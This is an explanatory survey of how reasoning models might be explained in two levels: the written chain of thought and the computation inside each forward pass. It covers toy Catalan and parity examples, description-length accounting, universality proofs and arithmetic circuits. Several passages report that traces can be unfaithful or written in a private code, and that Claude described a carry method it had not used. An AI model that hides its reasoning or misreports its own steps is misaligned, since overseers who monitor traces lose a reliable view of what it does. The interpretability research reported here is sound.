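# Explaining reasoning models in two levels: the written trace and the computation behind each token

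## What is a two-level explanation of a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text, called its trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. A two-level explanation of such a model has two parts. The first is a procedure that a person can follow in the trace, such as listing the cases, trying the first, dropping it, and trying the next. The second is an account of how the network produces each small piece of that text from everything before it. If both parts turned out to be short, they might together explain a large neural network as a whole in terms people can check, which nobody has yet done.

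### How a language model produces text

Language models process text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token can be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a large language model as a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word (in practice, every next token). In the book's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. One run of the network, from the text so far to those probabilities, is called a forward pass. The software around the network then picks one token, either at random, favouring the likely ones, or by taking the most likely one, which is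 called "greedy" decoding. This step is called sampling. The software adds the token to the text and runs the network again. The forward pass and the sampling together make up the step function, which maps the text so far to the next token.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a kind of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. The first, attention, computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the position's vector. The second component then transforms each position's vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute the probabilities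 for the next token.

Attention lets a number written two hundred tokens back affect the next token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports a simple case from a loop-counting task, in which one attention component picks out the earlier token "Step 4" while the model generates "Step 5".

People first got language models to write out their steps with prompts such as "let's think step by step". Reasoning models are trained to do it. The model produces a trace and an answer, the answer earns a reward if it is right, and training makes the token choices behind rewarded answers more likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in its pure form this method never grades the trace directly, only its contribution to a good answer. This helps anyone who wants to read the trace,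 because it hasn't been trained to look respectable, but it may be hard to follow because it hasn't been trained to be clear either.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside the forward pass. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into components, describe what each component does, and test whether the descriptions hold. Complete reverse engineering would give a full account of what a network computes on all inputs, in terms people can check. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends that goal but acknowledges that it may be impossible and that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests the field can devise.

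Two of the best-known teams have turned to nearer-term goals. Google DeepMind's team did so during 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's did so during 2026, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Cammarata (2026) does not share this pessimism, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current models already have a function people can understand.

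### Tokens as the only state

A reasoning model may run its network thousands of times for one answer, so an explanation also has to cover what passes from one run to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recursion:

S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's input, M is the step function, and the plus sign means "append". In each cycle, M takes the whole sequence so far and returns one token to append. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Because M involves a random draw, it is strictly a function only if the random seed counts as part of its input.

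Levy and colleagues compare a reasoning model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person has ten seconds to read the board and add one word. Then their memory resets to what it was when they first walked in, and the next ten seconds begin. They would write down intermediate results to use later, but they might do several sums mentally and record only the last. They might also use abbreviations that a visitor would misread or not understand. The board stands for the trace, and the ten seconds stand for the limited work one forward pass can do. Unlike an ordinary scratchpad, which supplements a person's memory, the board is the only memory this person has of their earlier work.

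To save time, working systems also store the keys and values computed for every earlier token at every layer, and keep them between cycles. This store, called the KV cache, at first seems to contradict the description above. For a model with four billion parameters, it takes up about 136 kilobytes per token, far more than the token itself.

The tokens nevertheless determine everything in the cache. Each layer computes its keys and values by applying fixed matrices to its input vectors. Those vectors come from the layer below, and at the lowest layer each vector depends only on the token at its position. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the vectors before it. If the cache were deleted, running the model on the same tokens would therefore produce the same keys and values again.

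*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this on six models of 135 million to four billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without, using greedy decoding, and the text was identical every time. The models are small, but the result follows from the architecture, so it does not depend on size. It does require the arithmetic to run in the same order, since rounding can otherwise differ slightly. In layers whose attention covers only a recent window of text (29 of the 34 layers in one of the models), rebuilding a key takes the token's position within the window as well as its vector. That position is a fact about the sequence, so it gives the model no private memory.

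It would be a mistake to conclude that a model makes no use of unwritten work. When the network processes token 200, attention can draw on vectors at token 150 that hold results the model never printed. Those results are fully determined by the first 150 tokens, so the recursion stands, but a reader of the text does not see them. (The person in the room would be working out the same unwritten notes afresh on every visit.)

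This is limited because information in the network moves only up through the layers and forward along the text. It can return to the early layers only as a written token, as Korbak and colleagues show in a diagram. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the trace at some point. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain that can avoid the trace.

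### The Catalan example

That the trace is state does not make it an explanation. Levy and colleagues show the gap by replacing the language model with something much simpler, a function that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. The first is C(0) = 1, and each later one comes from all those before it:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0)

The function pairs the list so far with the same list reversed, multiplies each pair and adds the products. Given the request "6th?", it appends 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42 on successive calls. The last call pairs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 with 14, 5, 2, 1, 1 and gets 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42.

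The function needs all five earlier numbers to compute 42, but the list doesn't include the rule it uses. Levy and colleagues observe that people would find it odd to call 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 an explanation of how the function produced 42. They ask why a language model's intermediate steps should be any different.

More than one rule fits these numbers, so a reader who knows some mathematics could guess a rule that the machine doesn't use. Each Catalan number also equals the previous one times (4n − 2)/(n + 1), which is 3 for the step from 14 to 42. A machine built on that shortcut would write the same list but use the early entries only to keep count. We can't tell the two machines apart by reading the list, but we can by changing an entry. If we change the 2 to a 3, the first machine writes 47 and the second still writes 42. Researchers run the same kind of test on real traces to find out whether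 the text is load-bearing, meaning that changing its content changes the answer.

Levy and colleagues use two further variants to expose two errors. The first error is to assume that the text is complete. In the variant that exposes it, a function computes two Catalan numbers per call and writes down only the second. Its list is 1, 5, 42 (the paper prints 1, 2, 5, apparently by mistake). To get from 5 to 42, the function must reconstruct the missing entries internally, including 14, which it never writes down. Every number on the list is correct, but the list omits three of the five results that lead up to 42.

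The other error is to assume that the model uses the text according to its ordinary meaning. Here the variant adds ten to each number before writing it, so the list runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. On each call, the function subtracts ten from every entry before computing, and at the end it subtracts ten from 52 and reports 42. It works as well as the original, but a reader who took the numbers at face value would misread every one. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise stand for something other than reconsidering.

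The variants also differ in how much of the explanation is at each level. The original function is easy to explain at two levels: the text extends a list until it reaches the sixth entry, and each step multiplies the list against its own reverse. The skipping variant has a shorter trace but needs a longer account of the step. The plus-ten variant keeps the same procedure but adds a code to the account of the step, and the trace is useless without that code. All of them still have short explanations, but someone who reads only the trace doesn't have one.

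The example shows what is possible, but how far it applies to language models is disputed. Levy and colleagues state without qualification that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation, meaning that the trace does not correctly report the factors and steps behind the answer. The studies they cite show only that traces can fail as explanations, not that they all do. Some found traces that omit factors that influenced the answer, and others trained models to answer correctly after irrelevant text. A reader therefore cannot assume that a given trace is faithful.

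Korbak and colleagues, who also view the trace as working memory, expect people to be able to read it by default because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words as humans do. Levy and colleagues raise this as a hypothesis but leave it open. They suggest that a private code would go against the model's training and might require extra computation at every step.

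### Three claims

The idea that a reasoning model has a compact two-level explanation consists of three claims, any one of which could be false while the other two are true.

One is that the text carries the procedure, meaning that the steps a reader finds in the trace are the steps that produce the answer. The trace need not be complete, since the skipping function's trace still tracks its procedure, only coarsely. The condition fails if the network settles on an answer early and the rest of the trace makes no difference, or if the words work as a code. It can also hold for hard problems and fail for easy ones, and the boundary between the two changes from model to model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

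Another claim is that each step is a set of simple heuristics, local rules that hold for some inputs, such as "the sum lies between 80 and 100". A second rule might fix the last digit as 5, which leaves 85 and 95, and a third would have to choose between them. None of these rules is an algorithm for addition, but enough of them together can produce the right token. They can also fail. Pan and colleagues describe models that handled arithmetic as though the order of the operations did not matter, which worked on problems with a fixed template but broke down when researchers shuffled the premises. The claim is about the computation inside the forward pass, so reading traces cannot settle it. It could be true even if the trace were written in code, and it would be false if every step were a dense calculation, however accurate the trace.

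The last claim is that the two accounts together are short, as measured by explanation length, the amount of description needed to reproduce the model's behaviour to a stated accuracy. This does not follow from the other two claims. Ten million heuristics may each be simple and still add up to an account too long for anyone to take in. The account could also be long if the model follows a clear procedure in every trace but a different one for every kind of problem.

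The answer also depends on how accurate an explanation someone wants. A few rules may cover most of a model's tokens, while the rest need a very long list of exceptions. A commenter on Gao's essay similarly argues that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it overturns the answer, which already involves all of the network's detail. Complete reverse engineering requires the most accuracy because it covers all inputs, including those a reasoning model answers without writing a trace.

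## Why might splitting the computation shorten the explanation?

Four things take up space in a two-level explanation, so its length is a sum:

explanation length = step rules + choice rules + key + leftover

The step rules describe how the step function computes a token. The choice rules describe the procedure in the trace, that is, which step comes next and when to stop. The key gives the meaning of the written tokens, and it is very short if the words have their ordinary meanings. For the Catalan machine that added ten to every number, the key is "subtract ten". The leftover lists corrections for every case where the model behaves in a way the other three parts don't predict.

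### Counting in bits

Sums like this come from the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between theories of some data. In its basic version, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* sets out, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

A two-part code first writes down a hypothesis, which takes L(H) bits, and then writes down the data with the hypothesis's help, which takes L(D|H) bits. Here the data are the model's behaviour. The step rules, choice rules and key make up the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the length of the leftover. A vague theory is short but needs many corrections, while a theory with a separate clause for every case needs none but is as long as the data.

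ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through a small example. (ARC is a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks.) A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates takes eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the leftover is 256 bits, one for each combination. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes one bit to state and brings the total, explanation plus leftover, down to about 107 bits. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "X or not X". This takes 23 bits and leaves nothing over. ARC concludes that a lookup table is a good enough explanation when nothing else has a lower total.

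*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part code to neural networks and counts much the same things: the length needed to describe a network's parts, to describe the wiring between them, to put the parts into human terms, and to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong. Splitting a part into smaller ones makes each description shorter but adds wiring, and the new parts may be harder to put into human terms. The split shortens the explanation only if it saves more length than it adds, and the same is true of splitting a computation into written steps.

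There is no agreed way to measure these lengths for a real forward pass. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for finding the parameters that matter on each pass, but acknowledges that a short description of those parameters is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out a further problem with two-part codes, which is that they require choosing how precisely to write down the network's parameters, and that choice affects the balance between the two parts. For now, the sum is more useful for comparing explanations of the same behaviour than for measuring any one of them.

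### The parity of 20 bits

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose a machine reads 20 bits and outputs their parity in a single step. We could describe it with a table listing every input and its answer. Each extra bit doubles the number of inputs, so the table has 2^20, or 1,048,576, rows.

Now suppose the machine writes down the parity so far after each bit. If the input begins 1, 0, 1, 1, the trace begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Each token depends only on the previous token and the next bit, so four rows cover every case:

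| Parity so far | Next bit | Token to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The choice rule is a loop that starts from 0, takes the next unread bit, and stops after the twentieth. The key is "1 means odd so far". For 1,000 bits, the same four rows would be enough, but the number of rows in the answer table would have 302 digits.

The machine could also write less often. If it writes a token after every k bits, each step has to combine k new bits with the last parity, which takes 2^(k+1) rows. (With all 20 bits in one step there is no earlier parity, so the count is 2^20.)

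| Bits per step | Tokens written | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

This comparison makes the trace look better than it should, because the answer table is the worst available description. The rule "output 1 if the number of ones is odd" defines parity in one line, whether or not the machine writes anything. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) uses the term "null interpretation" for evaluating a network component on every possible input, which gives no understanding of how the component works. A network that answers at once could also avoid the million-row table by computing the parity of each pair of bits, then pairing up the results and repeating until one bit is left, which takes five rounds and 19 copies of the four-row table.

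The trace reduces the amount of mechanism the network needs. Each step needs one copy of the four-row table and a way to find the next bit. Without a trace, a single pass must handle all 20 bits together, and whoever explains the network has to find and check the mechanism that does this.

In practice, training often fails to find a one-pass solution. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, note that transformers can in principle compute parity in one pass but struggle to learn it on long inputs because flipping any single bit flips the answer. A transformer can represent such a function only with very finely balanced weights, which training rarely reaches. With a trace, the weights need much less precise balancing. They trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, and the models succeeded when the trace included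 at least about every third running parity. The models failed with sparser traces, so they could move only a little way down the table above.

The example also assumes that the machine makes no errors. If a real model got 1% of the 20-bit inputs wrong at random, listing the exceptions would take about 85,000 bits even in the most efficient code, far more than the table, the loop and the key together.

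### How simple can a step be?

If the trace can be as long as we like, each step can be as simple as a weighted sum, as Malach (2023) shows in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. A linear predictor multiplies the tokens so far by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, it writes 1 when the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A linear predictor that answers at once can't compute even the parity of two bits, x and y. With one intermediate token, it can:

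- Write a = 1 if x + y is at least 2, and a = 0 otherwise.
- Write 1 if x + y − 2a is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

For the input 1, 1, the first token is 1, the second sum is 0, and the answer is 0. For 1, 0, the first token is 0, the second sum is 1, and the answer is 1. This works because choosing a token turns a sum into a yes or a no, which later sums can use.

Malach's theorem extends the trick to whole circuits. If a circuit of T threshold gates computes a function, a linear predictor can compute the same function by writing T tokens, one for each gate. Such circuits can reproduce any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can carry out, with a number of gates polynomial in the running time. Linear predictors can also learn these computations efficiently if the training texts include every intermediate token. Malach stresses that this doesn't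 remove the difficulty, because someone has to supply those texts, which may be expensive or impossible.

Malach defines length complexity as the smallest number of tokens T such that, for every function in a given class, some predictor of a given kind reaches the right answer at token T. For the parity of any chosen subset of n bits, linear predictors need at most on the order of log n tokens, because each sum can take in all the bits at once. Predictors that take the parity of up to k bits per step need about n/k tokens, much as in the table above. Larger steps shorten the trace, but the work of learning them with the usual gradient-based methods grows exponentially with k.

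Malach also tested very simple steps in practice. A network with 775 million parameters and no attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from texts that spelled out the multiplication algorithm. It got 96.9% of test problems exactly right, while GPT-4, then a leading model, got 5.3%.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a short explanation, because it gives every position in the trace its own set of weights. A circuit of a million gates becomes a trace of a million tokens, each with its own rule. Each step is simple, but the rules together are as long as the circuit. The parity loop has a short explanation because it uses the same four rows at every step.

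Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that when a predictor applies one fixed rule at every position, the number of training examples it needs can be independent of the length of the trace. Transformers are closer to this case because they use the same weights for every token. But the same weights can act as different rules in different contexts, so reusing them does not guarantee that the step rules are short.

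### A computer in 2,027 rules

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) show that an existing language model can run any program with one fixed set of short rules. They start from a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input. Their machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, and they translate it into 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols. Each rule reads two neighbouring symbols and adds one symbol to the end of the text, except for 16 rules that add two. The two-symbol window then moves along by one. The text acts as a circular queue, in which symbols leave the front and rejoin at the back, sometimes changed.

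They put the rules in the system prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and removed all randomness from its output. They then tested all 2,027 rules, and the model applied each one correctly. Since running a program consists only of applying these rules, the model can simulate the universal machine on any input, given enough text.

The traces are very long. A Turing machine works by moving a head along its tape. With n symbols in the queue, moving the head one place left takes 2n rule applications, and moving it one place right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 rule applications to move left and 980,400 to move right.

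A short list of rules also doesn't make every behaviour easy to explain. A program for sorting a list and a program for playing chess would run on the same 2,027 rules and differ only in their starting text. To know what the machine was doing, a reader would need a key to the encoding and an explanation of the program. The rules also describe only what Gemini writes under this prompt, not how its forward pass finds the matching rule.

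Other proofs construct a transformer for the purpose and reach similar conclusions. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the program and the context window (the stretch of text the model can read at once) is large enough. *Position* (2026) objects to proofs in which the window or the numerical precision grows with the input, because they describe a family of models rather than one fixed model. Real models have a fixed window, and the software around them controls what stays in it.

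What a step can do alone also has known limits. Amiri and colleagues recount that transformers without a trace can solve only problems that circuits of bounded depth can solve, while traces of polynomial length let them solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. These results don't establish what training produces. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), another universality proof, notes that the existence of such a transformer does not imply that a transformer effectively learns to work this way.

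### How short can the trace be?

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) ask for the minimum number of tokens a model needs. They use a simplified picture of the forward pass called a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can move within the text but doesn't limit calculation. Wherever we cut the text in two, only two things can pass from the earlier part to the later part: a summary of a fixed number of bits, made without knowledge of the later part, and a fixed number of individual tokens, which the later part selects by attention.

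One of their tasks, majority, is to decide whether a string of n bits contains more ones than zeros. They prove that the trace must grow at least in proportion to n. To do this, they suppose the trace is much shorter and construct a set of possible beginnings for the string. These beginnings have the same bits everywhere that attention selects at any step, but different numbers of ones elsewhere. There are more beginnings than possible summaries, so two beginnings must share a summary. For some ending, those two require opposite answers. But the model receives identical information in both cases, so it writes the same trace and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

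In this picture, parity needs no trace, because the later part needs only one bit from the earlier part, its parity. But Amiri and colleagues prove that parity needs a trace proportional to the input length n if each attention component can attend to only one position. With Malach's linear predictors, parity needs at most about log n tokens. So how long a trace the task needs depends on what a single step can do.

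Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on majority and two other hard tasks, with inputs of size 5 to 101 and 500 problems per size. Accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing with reasoning switched off, but was nearly perfect with it on. With reasoning on, the number of tokens grew roughly in line with input size on the hard tasks and levelled off on easy ones, such as checking whether two strings are equal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. It used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101-bit majority problems, and its accuracy on the larger majority problems fell to about 75%.

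These results fit the theory, but the number of tokens a model writes is a poor measure of the number it needs. On the other two hard tasks, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at the largest size while writing a solution of only 200 words. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as a sign that its usual reasoning is inefficient.

Work can therefore move from the step into the text, which makes the trace longer. The proofs show which trade-offs are possible, but not which ones a trained model makes. With its internal reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 often failed to count the bits one at a time even when the prompt told it to. Instead, it refused or went straight to a total, which was sometimes wrong. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives that the best length for a trace falls as models become larger and more capable, because each step captures more of the task. If so, more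 of the explanation will have to come from the step rules in stronger models.

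## What do researchers find inside a single step?

Researchers have to look inside the forward pass to find the step rules. Their most detailed results are about arithmetic, which is useful to study because each prompt has one right answer that a network could reach in very different ways. The network might have memorised a table of sums or learned something like the method children learn at school.

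### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found neither. They studied Llama 3 (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt was just an arithmetic problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model had to give the whole answer as its next token. Llama 3 can do this because it has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. Most of the detailed findings come from the smaller Llama, and the other models gave similar results.

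The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network matter. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved every component's output. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the saved version. If the correct answer, 158, became less likely, or the answer to the first prompt, 38, became more likely, the component mattered. They repeated this for each component at each position, with 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations.

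Researchers call the set of components that matter for a task a circuit. In this arithmetic circuit, a few attention heads (attention operations that run side by side within a layer) copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position, where the "=" stands. The feed-forward components, the second part of each layer, then produce the answer there. From about layer 16 of 32, a simple classifier could read the correct answer from the vector at that position. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each component outside it with its average over arithmetic prompts. The circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance.

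A feed-forward component consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the output. Explaining a neuron therefore means identifying the inputs that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the arithmetic right, and researchers could interpret many of them. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number in the problem is even, or when it falls within a certain range. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem often don't raise the scores of particular answers, and seem instead to compute information that later layers use.

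It takes more than one neuron to determine the answer. The one just described raises the scores of 31 numbers about equally. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three. In the real model, many more neurons each add a little to the score of 158, in no particular order, which is why Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

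The researchers defined types of heuristic by hand and sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into them. To test whether the types mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, on prompts to which that heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The loss was only partial because other heuristics still pushed the model towards the right answer.

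In a second, stricter test, the researchers used only the numbers in each prompt to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the strongest neurons of those types. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy almost to zero. The labels can therefore be used to predict which neurons a given sum depends on, not just to describe the plots.

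The labels predict mistakes less well. The arithmetic problems that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, though Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. Together, however, those neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. To predict the model's errors, an explanation would need the strength of every neuron on every prompt as well as the list of rules. In the sum for explanation length, those strengths are part of the leftover.

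The rules a model uses within a single step also take long to describe. The rule "add the two numbers" takes one line, while a table of all additions with results up to 1,000 has 501,501 rows. The bag of heuristics falls between these two in length. It has about 3,200 neurons for addition, each with its own pattern and its own set of answers it makes more likely. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation serve no other operation, so all four operations together need more than twice as many neurons as addition alone.

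The study can find only patterns that people recognise, because people chose the types of heuristic. Its findings also may not apply to a model that splits numbers into single digits, which could work quite differently because the schoolbook method needs separate digits.

### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It uses a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The researchers first train a "replacement model", in which 30 million features stand in for the feed-forward neurons. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often has a meaning that people can recognise. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on the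 way to the output. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, and it includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph shows two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this feeds a feature for sums near 92.
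- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so a rough estimate within five of the correct answer is enough, and the model doesn't have to carry a 1.

This account is simpler than one involving 3,200 neurons. The last-digit path amounts to the one-digit addition table, and it is exact. If the estimate is always close enough, the two paths together correctly add any two-digit numbers, though neither path alone determines the answer. Whether to call that an algorithm or a pair of heuristics is mostly a matter of taste. A more important difference between the studies is that Lindsey and colleagues simplified their graphs by hand, grouping related features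 and removing the weaker connections, which explains part of the simplicity.

The model also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Reuse shortens the step rules, because one entry covers many situations. But the explanation must also cover how the model recognises that a reference list requires addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

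### What models write about their own steps

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer to the worded question contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, so the reply described a method the model had not used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in human text, but learned to add through whatever training adjustments made its predictions more accurate.

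The model wrote this explanation after the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later steps could have used that text, and the model might really have followed the schoolbook method. The example shows that we can't learn the step rules by asking the model, but it doesn't show that traces misreport what models do.

A single sum is weak evidence, but other researchers have tested the same thing with their own rules. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to answer four kinds of problem at once, without written reasoning. The tasks were sorting a list, looking up a colour by subtracting one table entry from another, solving chess puzzles, and playing an invented game on a four-by-four board in which a piece can capture only from every other square. After training, they asked the models to explain their moves and state the rules.

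The models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the invented game did not improve to match. Their explanations of the game often relied on made-up rules, such as one about the square between the two pieces. Both models could usually explain how they had sorted a list, but ascending order is an obvious guess, so a correct explanation may have been a guess too. In a variant of the table task where the hidden rule was to add the two entries, the trained models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before training.

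Both models learned to play the invented game when the researchers instead rewarded good moves and let the models reason in text first. Even with this written reasoning, neither learned to state the rules correctly, and gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know them.

The models may have failed because of their very narrow training, which on chess damaged their ability to write coherent explanations of any kind. Larger models with broader training may do better. Even so, a model's account of its own step is a hypothesis that someone has to check against the network.

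### Small networks with clean algorithms

Researchers have found much neater steps in small networks trained on a single task. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the connections in a 16-node tree and names the root and a goal, and the network has to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

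It does so by backward chaining, which means working back from the goal. Suppose the path is 3, 8, 5, 12, with 12 as the goal, and the network has to write the node after 3. In the first layer, attention attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal, 12, to the last position. In the second layer, attention looks up 12 and copies its parent, 5, to the last position. The third layer finds 8 in the same way, and the fourth finds 3. Since the path has reached 3, the next token is 8.

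The model correctly writes the path from the root down to the goal, but the computation behind each token works from the goal up to the root. The written order is therefore misleading about how the model searched for the path.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing a layer's attention output with the same layer's output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the explanation is right, this should have no effect, and it had almost none for paths of up to five edges. The limit is five because the model has six layers and the first has to prepare the list.

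For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once. It stores the results at positions whose own content it no longer needs, then joins them. If this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that favours any child of the current node that has children of its own. Backward chaining therefore explains only part of what the network does, and it doesn't explain how the attention heads in the last two layers behave on long paths.

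This network does its search inside each step, but in *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) studied a case where most of the computation is written out in the trace. They trained networks with two layers and one attention head per layer on parity and similar tasks, with a trace that records the running result after each input. As in the parity loop, the network needs a way to find the next bit and a rule for combining it with the last result.

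The network finds the next bit by doing arithmetic on positions. With 20 input bits, the marker that ends the input is at position 21. To write the eighth running parity, the network starts from position 28, which holds the seventh. Attention in the first layer locates the end marker, and the feed-forward component then computes 28 − 21 + 1 = 8. Attention in the second layer fetches the eighth bit. The last feed-forward component combines that bit with the seventh parity, which is already at the current position. Cabannes and colleagues call the fetching part of this circuit an iteration head.

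The same fetching circuit works for every task of this type and only a small rule changes, so the rule for each step is about as short as it can get. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy its input, then retrained only the second feed-forward component on parity, and the network reached 100% accuracy. When they blocked attention to the end marker or, separately, to the current bit, accuracy fell almost to chance.

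Networks don't always find this solution. Those with shorter vectors had trouble with the subtraction, and some learned to read only every second position, where they had stored two bits together. For parity, even a one-layer network learned to write correct traces, although one layer is too few for an iteration head. The trace was the same in each case, as with the two Catalan machines.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the combining rule. In the hardest of its tasks, the input is a list of ways to rearrange five objects, and the trace gives the combined arrangement after each one. There are 60 possible arrangements and 60 possible moves, so the rule has to cover 3,600 pairs. The arrangements are the states of a finite-state automaton, which is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving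 between them.

They traced the rule mainly to the feed-forward components in the last few layers of a network similar to GPT-2. The neurons there specialise by result. Each is active on some of the pairs that lead to a particular state, and it raises the score of that state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, and 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. To check that the states were distinct, they compared the sets of neurons, A and B, that were active on two prompts:

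overlap = (neurons in both A and B) / (neurons in either A or B)

The overlap was close to 1 when the two prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states, as one would expect of an automaton.

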